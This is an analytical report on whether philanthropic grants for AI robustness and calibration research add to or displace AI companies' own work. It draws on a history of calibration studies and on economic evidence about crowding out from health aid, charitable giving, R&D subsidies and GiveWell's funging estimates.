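Philanthropists are still entering areas close to company work. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* describes a project to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) safer and more reliable by having them learn constraints. Companies that sell agents have an obvious interest in such improvements, so the case for the grant depends heavily on the method.

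### Defences that companies deployed

Companies began to publish their own defences for chatbots soon after these became popular. Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens users' requests and another model's answers, in December 2023. In April 2024 OpenAI described training a model to prioritise a developer's instructions over conflicting text from users or web pages. In January 2025 Anthropic described Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's automated tests, the filters cut the share of hostile requests that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while adding 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic began using filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

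MIT's strong form of adversarial training came more than seven years before Anthropic's filters, but that gap does not measure the head start that outside funding provided. Google researchers had proposed adversarial training before MIT improved it, and Anthropic's defence puts separate filters around a model, whereas adversarial training changes the model itself. Companies also had strong commercial reasons to build filters as soon as the public could type anything into a chatbot. They would very probably have done so without the university grants, though perhaps with less expertise.

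Expertise may be the better route to look for, because several grantees or their colleagues later worked with companies. Madry took charge of OpenAI's preparedness team in 2023, and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Robey, a postdoctoral researcher in Kolter's group, is also affiliated with Gray Swan, a start-up that aims to build models that resist attacks. If grants helped train such people, companies got skilled staff and advisers who might otherwise have gone into other subjects. But Madry and Kolter were prominent for reasons that had little to do with a grant of this size. When a company hires a professor, it may also end some of the independent research the funder was paying for.

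There is much less direct evidence that companies adopted grant-funded defences. FAR.AI states in an announcement that its research on robustness and other topics has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but gives no example. An organisation raising money has a reason to make this claim, so a grantmaker should ask for the name of a company, the practice that changed and someone there who can confirm it. The lack of public examples is only weak evidence against such influence, because companies rarely explain how they built their filters.

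### How calibration research developed

The sequence for calibration is easier to follow because there were fewer large grants and companies published several of the main studies.

| Date | Main result | Researchers | Known backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | A simple correction for overconfident networks | University group | US government, Gates Foundation |
| December 2020 | Three leading language models are badly calibrated | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch Research | Bosch employed two of the authors |
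| May 2022 | GPT-3 learns to state its confidence in words | Oxford, OpenAI | OpenAI employed one of the authors |
| July 2022 | Larger models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 2024 | Llama 2 learns to state confidence in long answers | Stanford | Coefficient Giving, US government, companies |
| September 2025 | Common tests reward confident guessing | OpenAI, Georgia Tech | OpenAI employed most of the authors |

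*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks had become worse calibrated even as their accuracy improved. Its remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If a network gives two possible answers raw scores of 4 and 2, it is 88% confident in the higher-scoring one. With a temperature of 2, the scores become 2 and 1, and confidence falls to 73%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

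Temperature scaling, a calibration method published in 2017, was a cheap and lasting result. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) called it "popular and widely adopted" and used it as the main standard of comparison. The 2017 paper's acknowledgements list three NSF grants, the Office of Naval Research and the Gates Foundation. This is the clearest case of philanthropic funding behind a widely used calibration method. But the Gates Foundation works mainly on health and poverty, and no funder with a plan for AI safety contributed to the method's success.

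Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, then tested whether the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave their answers matched how often those answers were right, and found that they clearly did not. All three models came from large technology companies. Jiang and colleagues improved the match by training the models further, by correcting the probabilities afterwards and by changing the questions or answers, and they released their code.

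*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, July 2022) reported that Anthropic's largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided that each option had a letter and the model answered with the letter. Calibration improved as models grew from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These results cannot be compared directly with those of 2020 because the tasks and formats differ. Still, part of the calibration problem seems to have shrunk as companies built larger models. A funder in early 2021 could reasonably have concluded that language models needed a calibration programme, but a three-year grant to solve that part of the problem would have added little by its end.

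Other parts of the calibration problem did not shrink. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback, as chatbots are, looked miscalibrated until the researchers adjusted the temperature. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. The models did this well on the kinds of questions used in training, and the ability partly carried over from trivia to mathematics and code, but their probabilities on those new tasks were poorly calibrated.

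The temperature adjustment is the best evidence that a company used outside calibration research. Kadavath and colleagues cite the 2017 paper among earlier work on calibration, and their correction uses the same idea. But they used it in an experiment rather than a product, and Anthropic might have thought of it without the paper, since developers already used a temperature setting to control how varied a model's text is.

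### Two similar studies in 2022

Two months before the Anthropic study, Lin, Hilton and Evans (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022) taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a confidence such as "90%" to its answers. They trained it on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly additions and subtractions of varying difficulty, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to the share of questions of that type it got right. For example, if GPT-3 solved 30% of a certain kind of subtraction, they trained it to state 30% on every question of that kind.

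Lin and colleagues then tested the model on different types of questions. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), compared with 0.34 for a constant confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a constant confidence (0.155 against 0.153). They believed this was the first time a model had expressed calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language.

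Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the Oxford researchers' study as "quite similar" to theirs and very recent. The two studies were published two months apart, which is too short for one of that size to have started in response to the other, so the groups almost certainly worked independently. Both had measured the probability a model assigns to the word "True" when asked about its own answer, and on that question a grant to the Oxford researchers would have brought the result forward by two months at most. The Anthropic researchers did not teach models to state their confidence in words, although they named this as an eventual aim, so the Oxford researchers' lead on that question was longer than a funder would infer from the publication dates alone.

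Companies also made some of the outside research possible. Lin and colleagues needed a model as capable as GPT-3 because smaller models were so bad at the arithmetic that always stating 0% confidence would have looked reasonably calibrated. They could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's paid service, and they chose their training method partly because the service made it easier. OpenAI's spending on GPT-3 in effect crowded in calibration research, though the researchers also worked with a colleague at OpenAI.

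Outside researchers also helped Anthropic, whose study relied on question sets they had written, including MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. Steinhardt and Song, both listed in the table of robustness grants, co-wrote MMLU, which came out in 2020, after Steinhardt's grant had begun. It is unclear how much of that grant, if any, went into MMLU, but the case shows how money for one subject can end up helping another. An evaluation that looked only for company use of robustness methods would miss this.

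### How much philanthropists paid for calibration

The only visible philanthropic contributions to calibration are the Gates Foundation's support in 2017, Coefficient Giving's share of the Stanford paper in 2024, and Effective Giving's gift to an author of the paper on scoring models' reasoning. None of the 21 areas in the 2025 call mentions calibration. The closest item on Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda concerns how people should estimate and communicate uncertainty about a system's safety, including the chance of rare failures that never appear in tests, rather than whether the system's own confidence is accurate.

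Philanthropy appears to have paid directly for little calibration research, at least compared with the $6.6 million or more for robustness. This comparison probably understates philanthropy's role. A general grant to a professor can pay for a calibration paper even if the grant's title doesn't mention calibration, and the joint programme with NSF was open to calibration research.

Philanthropies provided little money, but more might not have added much, because government agencies and companies were already paying for calibration research and other outsiders were ready to take up the questions that companies left. For example, one outside study, *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), found that GPT-3 had only a limited ability to learn expressions of doubt. After training, it was right 74% of the time when it added one and 83% of the time when it did not, so the expressions carried only a little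 information. When it learned expressions of certainty instead, its accuracy was 79% with or without them.

In May 2025, between the Stanford paper and OpenAI's, *UNCLE* introduced a benchmark for expressions of uncertainty in long answers. It also compared several ways of teaching a model to express doubt. One method showed the model pairs of answers to the same question, where one answer made only confident claims and the other admitted uncertainty. Another had the model revise its first answer and mark the doubtful claims. This work was close to the Stanford group's subject, which suggests that without a calibration grant, another university might publish similar research a year later, even if no company does.

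### Why coming first proves little

Publication dates don't show when a project started or why. Suppose a company begins a calibration project in January and publishes in December, while a university begins in March and publishes in June. The university's paper comes out six months earlier, which could suggest that it led to the company's result, but the company would have reached that result without it. Publication dates can also hide a university's influence. A company might abandon a project because a university has already solved the problem, and nobody outside the company would see the research it gave up.

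Both results can also have a common cause. Large language models gave university and company researchers the same new faults to study, and chatbots gave both groups an audience. Two groups responding to the same event will often publish within a year of each other, and which one publishes first depends mainly on luck and on how much checking each does.

Citations are weak evidence of influence, because researchers cite related work out of courtesy and to show what is new in theirs. An explicit statement of influence is stronger evidence. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that promising calibration results in the Gopher paper had led them to try several formats for multiple-choice questions, and the choice of format mattered a great deal. Gopher was a model from DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, so the best-documented influence on Anthropic's study came from another AI company rather than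 a grantee.

The 17 months between the Stanford and OpenAI papers are even harder to interpret because the two groups proposed different remedies. The gap is still growing if OpenAI never uses the Stanford group's method, but there may never have been a gap if OpenAI had already tried that method privately and rejected it. The dates don't show whether either is true, so a funder who wants to put a value on a head start needs evidence about the specific method.

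### The contribution of ordinary academic research

A broader argument for scepticism is that university researchers who do not think of themselves as working on AI safety still contribute a lot to it. Their field is so large that even if only a small part of their work is relevant, that part could match the output of everyone who works on safety deliberately.

One estimate from around 2020 put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. Assume there are 90,000, and that 90% of their work aims to make AI more capable. If a tenth of that work also makes current systems safer, and another 5% of all their work aims at this directly, then 14% of academic AI research bears on the safety of current systems. If a tenth of that 14% would also help with far more advanced AI, the relevant share is 1.4%, or the work of 1,260 people. Discounting this by 80%, because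 these people are not trying to solve the problem, leaves the equivalent of about 250 dedicated researchers. A review of dedicated safety research published in 2019 covered only about 110 researchers. The percentages before the discount are invented, but they show how a large field can matter even if little of its work is relevant.

Critics of the argument mostly dispute the discount, saying that the hardest problems of advanced AI need focused attention and that people with other aims will rarely solve them by accident. One critic guessed that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the valuable work. In the example, the 110 dedicated researchers would then account for that 70%, and all the academics together would be equivalent to 47 dedicated researchers, which implies a discount of 96%. Another objection is that much of this academic work also makes AI more capable, while dedicated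 research mostly favours safety. A third is that every cause gets help from neighbouring fields, so the argument may not make AI safety look less neglected relative to other causes. The argument's proponent accepted that the field was still very small compared with its importance.

These objections matter most to a funder concerned with extreme risks. For a funder who wants today's models to be robust and calibrated, ordinary academics are already working on the problem, so two of the discounts no longer apply. In the example, that leaves 14% of 90,000 academics, or 12,600 people. The history of calibration is consistent with this. Temperature scaling came from a university group with government and Gates Foundation support and no apparent connection to AI safety funders. Companies that use AI also contribute reliability work. A team deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics had to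 build extra models to spot unusual scans and check that each image showed the right body part.

The sceptical argument is strongest for the kind of grant that this history covers. Its main weakness, which also applies to total company spending, is that thousands of people can work on robustness without any of them working on a particular proposal. Some safety problems also depend on each other, so even a lot of robustness research will not help if another necessary part is missing.

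The critics' high discount supports the case for some grants. If academics contribute so little because they have other aims, a grant that changes a professor's aims could be worth much more than its size suggests. Moving a researcher from a 96% discount to an 80% discount makes the same year of work five times as valuable. Coefficient Giving's early grants could have worked this way for new professors who had not yet settled on their subjects. This is less likely for Tramèr, who was already doing the work Coefficient Giving wanted.

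## What studies of aid, charity and research subsidies found

Nobody appears to have measured how much company money a grant for AI reliability displaces. A funder who wants a base rate has to use estimates from other fields, mainly foreign aid, gifts to charities and public research funding. Those estimates range from each dollar given displacing more than a dollar of other people's spending to each dollar increasing that spending.

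### Health aid and governments' own budgets

Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, compared health aid with recipient governments' own health spending from 1995 to 2006. Each dollar of health aid to a government was associated with a fall of between 43 cents and $1.14, depending on the estimate, in that government's health spending from its own revenue. Aid to non-governmental organisations was associated with a rise in that spending. They filled gaps in the spending records with statistical estimates.

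David Roodman objected in *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (Center for Global Development, 2012) that the cause might run the other way, because governments that spend little on health may attract more aid. That would produce the same correlation without any displacement. Lu and colleagues had tried to rule this out by using earlier values of the data as instruments, meaning stand-ins that should be free of the reverse effect. Their technique includes a test of whether the instruments are valid, but the test becomes weak when there are too many. Roodman got the data and code almost two years after publication, and when he reduced the number of instruments, the test began to give bad results. He accepted that the correlation might be real and said only that its cause was uncertain.

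Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in *Retraction*, withdrew another critique, an essay that had attributed the result to a few outlying data points. They had mistakenly reported an analysis that ignored fixed differences between countries. The corrected analysis showed an effect about the same size as the original.

Van de Sijpe (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid reconsidered*, pointed out that some aid is off-budget, meaning that it never enters the recipient government's books, for instance because the donor pays an adviser directly. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own money on health and gets $20 million in aid, $8 million of it off-budget. Its books show $112 million. A researcher who subtracts the full $20 million will conclude that the government spent only $92 million of its own and that aid displaced 40 cents per dollar, though the government cut nothing. After allowing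 for off-budget aid, Van de Sijpe found at most limited displacement under assumptions he considered plausible. His study of education and health, *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (2013), found that failing to separate on-budget from off-budget aid had biased earlier estimates too. Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid*, replied that the distinction was valid but his conclusions were overstated, because the original data captured on-budget aid well enough.

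Later estimates mostly fall in the lower half of the original range. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), two of whom had worked on the 2010 study, gave that study's result as 46 cents, with a 95% confidence interval of 24 to 67 cents, in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed to Fully Measure the Displacement*. *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (Dieleman and Hanlon, 2013) used data from 119 countries over 16 years and found that governments cut their own health spending by 62 cents for each extra dollar of aid. When aid fell, government spending showed no statistically significant recovery, but the estimate was so imprecise that a substantial recovery remains possible. If displaced money doesn't come back, a temporary grant could leave a field with less funding than it had before.

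The newest of these studies, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. A 1% rise in on-budget health aid was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending a year later, with both measured as shares of the economy. At the sample's average levels of aid and spending, that is a fall of about 16 cents per dollar of aid, or about 52 cents if the effect builds up over the years as the model implies. This conversion is rough because aid levels vary so much between countries. Federspiel and Borghi found no displacement from off-budget aid. The on-budget result was fragile and disappeared when they measured aid and spending per person instead of as shares of the economy.

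These figures are all averages, and individual cases vary widely. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, found in the 2010 data that some governments cut their health budgets as aid grew, while others made no change or spent more. They suggested that aid for activities a government already funds may displace more government spending than aid that extends existing programmes. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the displacement model, in which the overlap between the two parties' work determines the displacement rate. They also cited evidence that US state and local governments displaced 10 to 75 cents of each dollar they received from a higher level of government.

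Aid that passes through a government's budget seems to crowd out 15 to 60 cents of the government's own spending per dollar, provided the correlation is at least partly causal. For aid that goes around the government, the evidence points to roughly zero. A grant to a university looks more like the second case, but one likely reason for the low figure is that governments often cannot see off-budget money coming and adjust to it. AI companies can easily see a published paper, so the low figure may not apply to them.

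### Development investors and Indian wind farms

Development finance institutions are government-backed investors that put about $90 billion a year into projects in poorer countries. They are supposed to finance what private investors would not, and critics often ask them to prove that they do. In *The Elusive Quest for Additionality*, Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel (2021) tested whether the usual statistical methods could provide that proof. They simulated investment decisions rather than collecting data, so they knew the true answer and could check whether the methods found it.

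The simulation starts with a list of projects, each with an expected return. The development investors pick projects within a band of returns until their money runs out. Private investors then finance whatever remains above a minimum return. If that minimum is 10%, everything the development investors finance is additional when they choose projects that return 8% to 10%, and none of it is when they choose projects that return 10% to 12%. A researcher sees only an imprecise measure of each project's return, so the two cases can look much the same.

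In these simulations the standard methods gave misleading answers, even with better data than researchers usually have. Comparing individual projects also failed. Publicly and privately financed projects could look alike even when every public investment was additional, and they could look very different even when public money crowded out private money, if the public investors had taken every project of a certain type. Carter and colleagues were equally sceptical of what investors and the firms they finance report about themselves. They recommend using whatever circumstantial evidence there is to estimate the probability that an investment is additional. Carter had become research director at the UK's development finance institution by the time the paper appeared, so he had some interest in the conclusion that nobody can demand firm proof. The simulation code is public, though, so the argument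 doesn't depend on trusting him.

Of these studies, this one has the setting most like a grantmaker's. A foundation that funds reliability research also picks from a list of proposals, and companies also take up some of the rest. An outsider will have the same trouble comparing the two sets of projects.

Researchers can occasionally get around the problem. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,350 wind farms in India, some of which had sold carbon credits under a United Nations scheme meant to support only projects that needed the money. It looked for subsidised farms that appeared more profitable than farms built without a subsidy. Since developers had built the less profitable farms unaided, they would very probably have built the more profitable ones unaided too. At least 52% of the approved credits went to these more profitable farms.

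The estimate is a minimum because it counts only the obvious cases, though it may wrongly include farms that looked profitable on paper but had costs the data don't show. The method would be hard to copy for research grants, since nobody can rank calibration projects by expected profit as they can rank windy sites. Still, the scheme's official checks for additionality failed at least half the time, so a paragraph in a proposal asserting that the work would not otherwise happen gives a funder little assurance.

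### Charities that stop asking for money

In studies of charity, the recipient's own response to a grant often causes the displacement. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011), James Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 American charities. Each dollar of government grants reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Almost all of the drop occurred because the charities cut back their fundraising after receiving the grant, rather than because donors heard about it and chose to give less.

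Governments don't hand out grants at random, so the estimate depends on finding influences on grants that don't separately affect donations. Whether a particular influence meets that condition is always open to argument. A later British study, *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014), made a cleaner comparison between charities that won national lottery grants and charities that applied and failed. Unlike the earlier estimate, it found that the grants did not reduce other income overall, and the effect was more positive for small charities. One-off lottery grants may give a charity less reason to relax its fundraising than steady government support does.

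The counterpart in AI research is a professor who wins a foundation grant and then writes fewer applications to the National Science Foundation. The field loses some money, although the professor saves the weeks the applications would have taken. A funder who considers only what companies will do can miss this effect.

### Subsidies paid to companies

The largest literature concerns public subsidies for firms' own research. David, Hall and Toole (2000), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of this literature and called the findings "ambivalent". A third of the 33 studies they compared reported that public money replaced private money. They also complained that researchers rarely specified the experiment they had in mind, so it was unclear what their estimates measured.

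Some of the confusion arises because researchers measure different things. Suppose a firm spends $10 million of its own money on research and then receives a $1 million subsidy. If it keeps spending its own $10 million, a study of total spending will report an increase, and a study of the firm's own spending will report no effect. Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment*, found both measures in use. Many economists reserve "additionality" for a rise in the firm's own spending. When they report no additionality, they may mean that the subsidy displaced none of that spending, which a charitable funder would consider a good result.

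Alonso-Borrego and colleagues listed 77 studies and found that in about 60% of them, subsidies added to private research. Their count gives a careful study of thousands of firms the same weight as a crude one. Becker, in *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment*, found that newer studies mostly reject crowding out and find that subsidies stimulate private research. Becker attributes this change to better statistics. Older studies did not account for the fact that firms that do a lot of research are more likely to apply for subsidies and would have done some of the subsidised work anyway. But this bias could also make subsidies look better than they are, if heavy spenders win more of them and a study simply compares winners with everyone else.

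Dimos and Pugh's *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies* (2016) is a meta-regression of 52 studies published since 2000. Meta-regression is a method that combines estimates from many studies to examine why they differ. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, among other things, Dimos and Pugh rejected crowding out but found no evidence of substantial additionality. In this report's terms, the typical displacement rate is somewhere near zero. A later survey, *The Effects of R&D Subsidies and Publicly Performed R&D on Business R&D* (2021), is a little more favourable to subsidies. Most of the studies it covers find that subsidies and private spending rise together, a minority find partial crowding out, and full crowding out appears only in small parts of some samples.

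The effect again varies around the average, and for AI the most important difference is between small and large firms. Becker describes a study of Israeli firms in which subsidies eventually stimulated research at small firms but had no statistically significant effect at large ones, apparently because the large firms won subsidies for projects they would have done anyway. In a Spanish study, some small firms would have done no research without public money, while firms that would have done research regardless increased their spending only very slightly. In British manufacturing, government funding had a positive effect in low-tech industries but no statistically detectable effect in high-tech ones. A large, rich AI company resembles the firms for which these studies found little or no effect.

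Studies disagree about how firm size affects crowding out. Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues (2016), in *Additionality or crowding-out?*, matched subsidised French firms with similar unsubsidised ones and compared the growth in their research spending between 1993 and 2009. They found either no additionality or outright substitution. Substitution was more extensive at firms with fewer than 100 workers and stronger at firms that also received research tax credits. Among firms with both kinds of support, those with subsidies between €145,000 and €1.8 million contributed significantly less of their own money than comparable firms, while a few with subsidies above €10 million contributed more. The data excluded manufacturers with fewer than 20 employees, the firms most likely to need a subsidy to do any research.

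The amount of support also seems to matter, but not consistently. A study of OECD countries cited by Becker found the strongest stimulation where governments paid for 4% to 11% of business research, and substitution where they paid for more than 20%. The French results for the very largest subsidies show the opposite. Both may be right, since one study compares countries and the other compares firms.

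Two studies of the American Small Business Innovation Research programme, which requires federal agencies to reserve part of their research budgets for small firms, reached different results. Scott Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that the programme's grants crowded out firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Few small firms publish their research spending, so his sample was small and probably unusual. Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, used the Department of Energy's confidential rankings of applicants to compare firms just above and just below the cut-off. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. The second-stage grant, of about $1 million, had no comparable effect.

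Howell's comparison is much more convincing, but she measured what happened to the firms, not what they would have spent on research without the grants, so her results don't directly contradict Wallsten's. They do give a reason for the first-stage effect, which is that the grants paid for prototypes that young firms had no other way to finance. A small early grant might work the same way for a start-up that builds tools to test AI models. It would be a mistake to expect the same of a grant that in effect saves OpenAI or Google money.

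### Research done outside the company

Studies of research at universities and public institutes come closer to the case of AI reliability research, because the money goes to researchers outside the companies that can use the results. Hardly any of these studies estimate how many cents of other funding each dollar displaces.

Studies that look at company spending tend to find that it rises with public research. The 2021 survey concludes that publicly performed research stimulates private research, with exceptions for some parts of it. Becker reports the same for university research in several countries, starting with a 1989 study of American states that found a large positive effect on industrial research. In Britain, drug companies place their laboratories near leading chemistry departments. But many of these studies are about geography. If a company moves its laboratory from one state to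 another to be near a university, research spending rises in the second state and falls in the first, and the national total stays the same.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* by using funding differences between disease areas that were unrelated to the areas' promise. These differences sometimes arise from the review rules of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. An extra $10 million of funding led to between two and three additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. This is good evidence that public research did not simply replace the companies' output. Companies may still have cut some of their own research spending, because free public science could help them produce more patents on a smaller budget.

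The most informative study for a grantmaker is probably *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, because it separates the effects of published knowledge, trained people and university inventions. To estimate these effects, they used changes in federal research budgets that depended on which politicians sat on the relevant committees of Congress. Published knowledge alone had little or no effect on research at established American companies. People trained at universities helped companies innovate, but university inventions substituted for the companies' own inventions and reduced their demand for in-house research.

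For reliability research, this would mean that a paper explaining why models become overconfident displaces little company work, a grant that trains doctoral students may crowd in company work, and a finished method that a company can add to its product displaces the most. The displacement model predicts the same ordering. But the companies in the study mostly worked in fields far from AI, and in many industries a published discovery takes years to become useful. An AI company can test a paper's code within days of reading it, so published knowledge may already affect company research more as an invention would.

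Grants to outsiders can also displace money from other research funders. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared researchers whose NIH applications narrowly succeeded with those whose applications narrowly failed. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. The effect was probably small because rejected researchers found other money and carried on. Publication counts are a poor measure of quality, and the comparison covers only applicants near the cut-off, so a grant to an exceptional or unusual project might add more. But marginal grants also fall near the cut-off, so grantmakers can't easily dismiss the result.

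### Higher pay instead of more research

Becker cites estimates that the pay of scientists and engineers makes up 50% to 60% of research budgets, so higher pay can absorb much of a subsidy. Training a new scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, employers compete for existing scientists. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found from American survey data that federal research spending raised their wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that ignoring this rise in wages made research policy look 30% to 50% more effective than it was.

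Suppose a field spends $100 million a year on research, 60% of it on pay, and a funder adds $10 million in the same proportions. If pay rates then rise by 5%, the $66 million now spent on staff buys as much work as about $62.9 million did before, so roughly $3.1 million of the new money pays for no additional work.

Companies that got no subsidy also have to pay the higher wages, so their research becomes more expensive and they may do less of it. Israel had a serious shortage of skilled workers at the time of the subsidy study described above. Small firms that won subsidies initially scaled down their other projects, perhaps because they had to move people to the subsidised one. The stimulating effect appeared only after the first year.

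Goolsbee studied decades of federal spending, whereas a single $1 million grant will have no visible effect on what AI researchers earn. Higher wages can still absorb a large share of the grant. If AI companies and universities together pay these researchers $10 billion a year, a 0.003% rise, too small for any survey to detect, costs $300,000, or 30% of the grant. The size of the effect depends on how easily people can enter the field. Reliability projects can hire from a large pool of computer scientists, which should keep the effect below Goolsbee's figures, except where a project needs one of the few people with experience of very large models. Funding for students increases the supply of researchers, which pushes wages down after a few years.

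### How far the evidence carries over

Studies of subsidies to firms are the most numerous, but they are the least applicable to grants for researchers outside the company. A subsidy usually obliges the company to carry out a particular project, and a tax credit lowers the cost of any additional research it does. According to Becker, a 1% fall in the cost of research raises a company's research spending by about 1% on average. A grant to a university gives an AI company a research result without obliging it to carry out a project or lowering the cost of its own research.

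The main reason subsidies stimulate research at small firms, which is that those firms lack money, also doesn't apply to the leading AI companies. They are short of staff and computing power. A grant to a university gives them no computing power, and no staff at least until the students graduate. Neither the favourable averages for subsidies nor Wallsten's dollar-for-dollar result is therefore a good guide to the effect of this kind of grant. Wallsten studied money paid directly to the firms whose own research budgets then shrank.

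The evidence on outsiders deserves the most weight, especially the studies by Azoulay and by Arora and their colleagues. It suggests that most publicly funded research displaces little company spending and sometimes increases it, except when companies can use the results directly. The evidence on health aid helps set an upper limit for ordinary cases. When donors paid governments directly for something those governments already bought, the central estimates of displacement were mostly around 50 cents per dollar of aid or a little more. A university project that only partly overlaps with company work should usually displace less.

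For a typical reliability grant to an outside group, a displacement rate between −20 and 50 cents of company money per dollar seems reasonable, with 20 cents as a starting point when nothing else is known. The aid studies support the upper end, but the lower end is closer to a guess because studies that find crowding in rarely express it in cents per dollar. The estimate should change a good deal depending on what a funder knows about the proposal, and the following ranges are also judgements.

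| Type of proposal | Company money displaced per grant dollar |
|---|---|
| A basic question, or a setting in which no company has a team | −20 to 10 cents |
| Applied work that partly overlaps with company projects | 10 to 50 cents |
| A usable method that a company team is already trying to develop | 50 to 100 cents, or more if several companies have such teams |

The proposal to study a model's confidence when it summarises hospital records would probably fall in the first row if we consider only the big AI companies. If a software firm that sells to hospitals is working on the same question, the second or third row fits better.

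Displacement may also take time to appear. In the studies that Alonso-Borrego and colleagues reviewed, companies' spending typically responded to subsidies after one to three years. AI companies could respond faster, since they have shown they can move staff within months. Even so, a check in the first year of a grant might miss displacement that appears later.

These ranges exclude money from other research funders, for which the risk of crowding out is higher. Jacob and Lefgren's result suggests that a strong applicant in a well-funded field will often find most of the money elsewhere, and Andreoni and Payne's 75 cents is a plausible high figure for a laboratory that stops applying once it has a grant. The British lottery study suggests a figure near zero for a one-off grant. Philanthropic funding for AI safety is expected to more than triple in 2026, so crowding out is probably near the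 high end of that range for well-known professors and near the low end for new researchers unknown to other funders.

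## Estimating what one grant adds

How much good a grant does depends on the displacement rate, the value of the project, how much of it somebody else would have done, and what that other party does with the money it saves. GiveWell has tried for years to estimate these factors for health charities, and its method needs only a few changes to work for research grants.

### GiveWell's method

*Revisiting leverage* (GiveWell, 2018) gives a hypothetical example in which a charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, causing the government to spend $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The charity's $5,000 therefore saves 1,000 − 250 = 750 additional lives, at a cost of about $6.67 per life.

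GiveWell used to calculate this differently. In 2011 it counted everyone's costs equally, which in this example gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 per life. From 2014 it discounted the government's costs if the government would otherwise have used the money less well. The discount here is half, so the cost is $7.50 per life. The current method counts only the charity's own money as a cost and subtracts what the government's money would otherwise have achieved.

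The choice of method made a large difference for charities whose programmes rely on funding from others. Governments and drug companies covered about 60% of the costs of one deworming charity's programmes, and GiveWell thought they would mostly have put those resources to less valuable uses. Accounting for this made the charity look twice as cost-effective as it did when GiveWell counted all costs equally. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, looked 20% less cost-effective, because other funders had paid for some of the distributions it had considered but not funded.

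The magic pills are an example of leverage. With funging, GiveWell subtracts what the other funder would have done anyway and adds what that funder does with the freed money. GiveWell applied this in 2024 to a programme that gives young children preventive medicine in the malaria season. It estimated a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell did not. In Togo the chance was 65%. GiveWell valued the alternative use of such a funder's money at about 14% of the value of the malaria programme. The share of the programme's value that remains in Togo is therefore about

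1 − 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.14 = 0.44

and in Sokoto it is about 0.83. On this rough calculation, displacement alone makes a grant in Sokoto almost twice as good as one in Togo. GiveWell's full estimates, which also reflect other differences between the two places, were about 30 times the value of giving people cash in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo. The more detailed model in GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) gives slightly smaller reductions for funging, between 7% and 51% depending on the location.

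When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, GiveWell's staff called them "necessarily subjective guesses". By then, GiveWell had paid for some outside scrutiny. Its *Center for Global Development* (2024) describes a $197,000 grant to that think tank to study why other funders don't already pay for programmes that seem so cheap and effective. Justin Sandefur led the study, and the researchers planned to interview health officials in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, international funds, government aid agencies, the Gates Foundation and the charities themselves. GiveWell worried that some interviewees would not speak frankly and that its funding of the study might raise concerns about bias.

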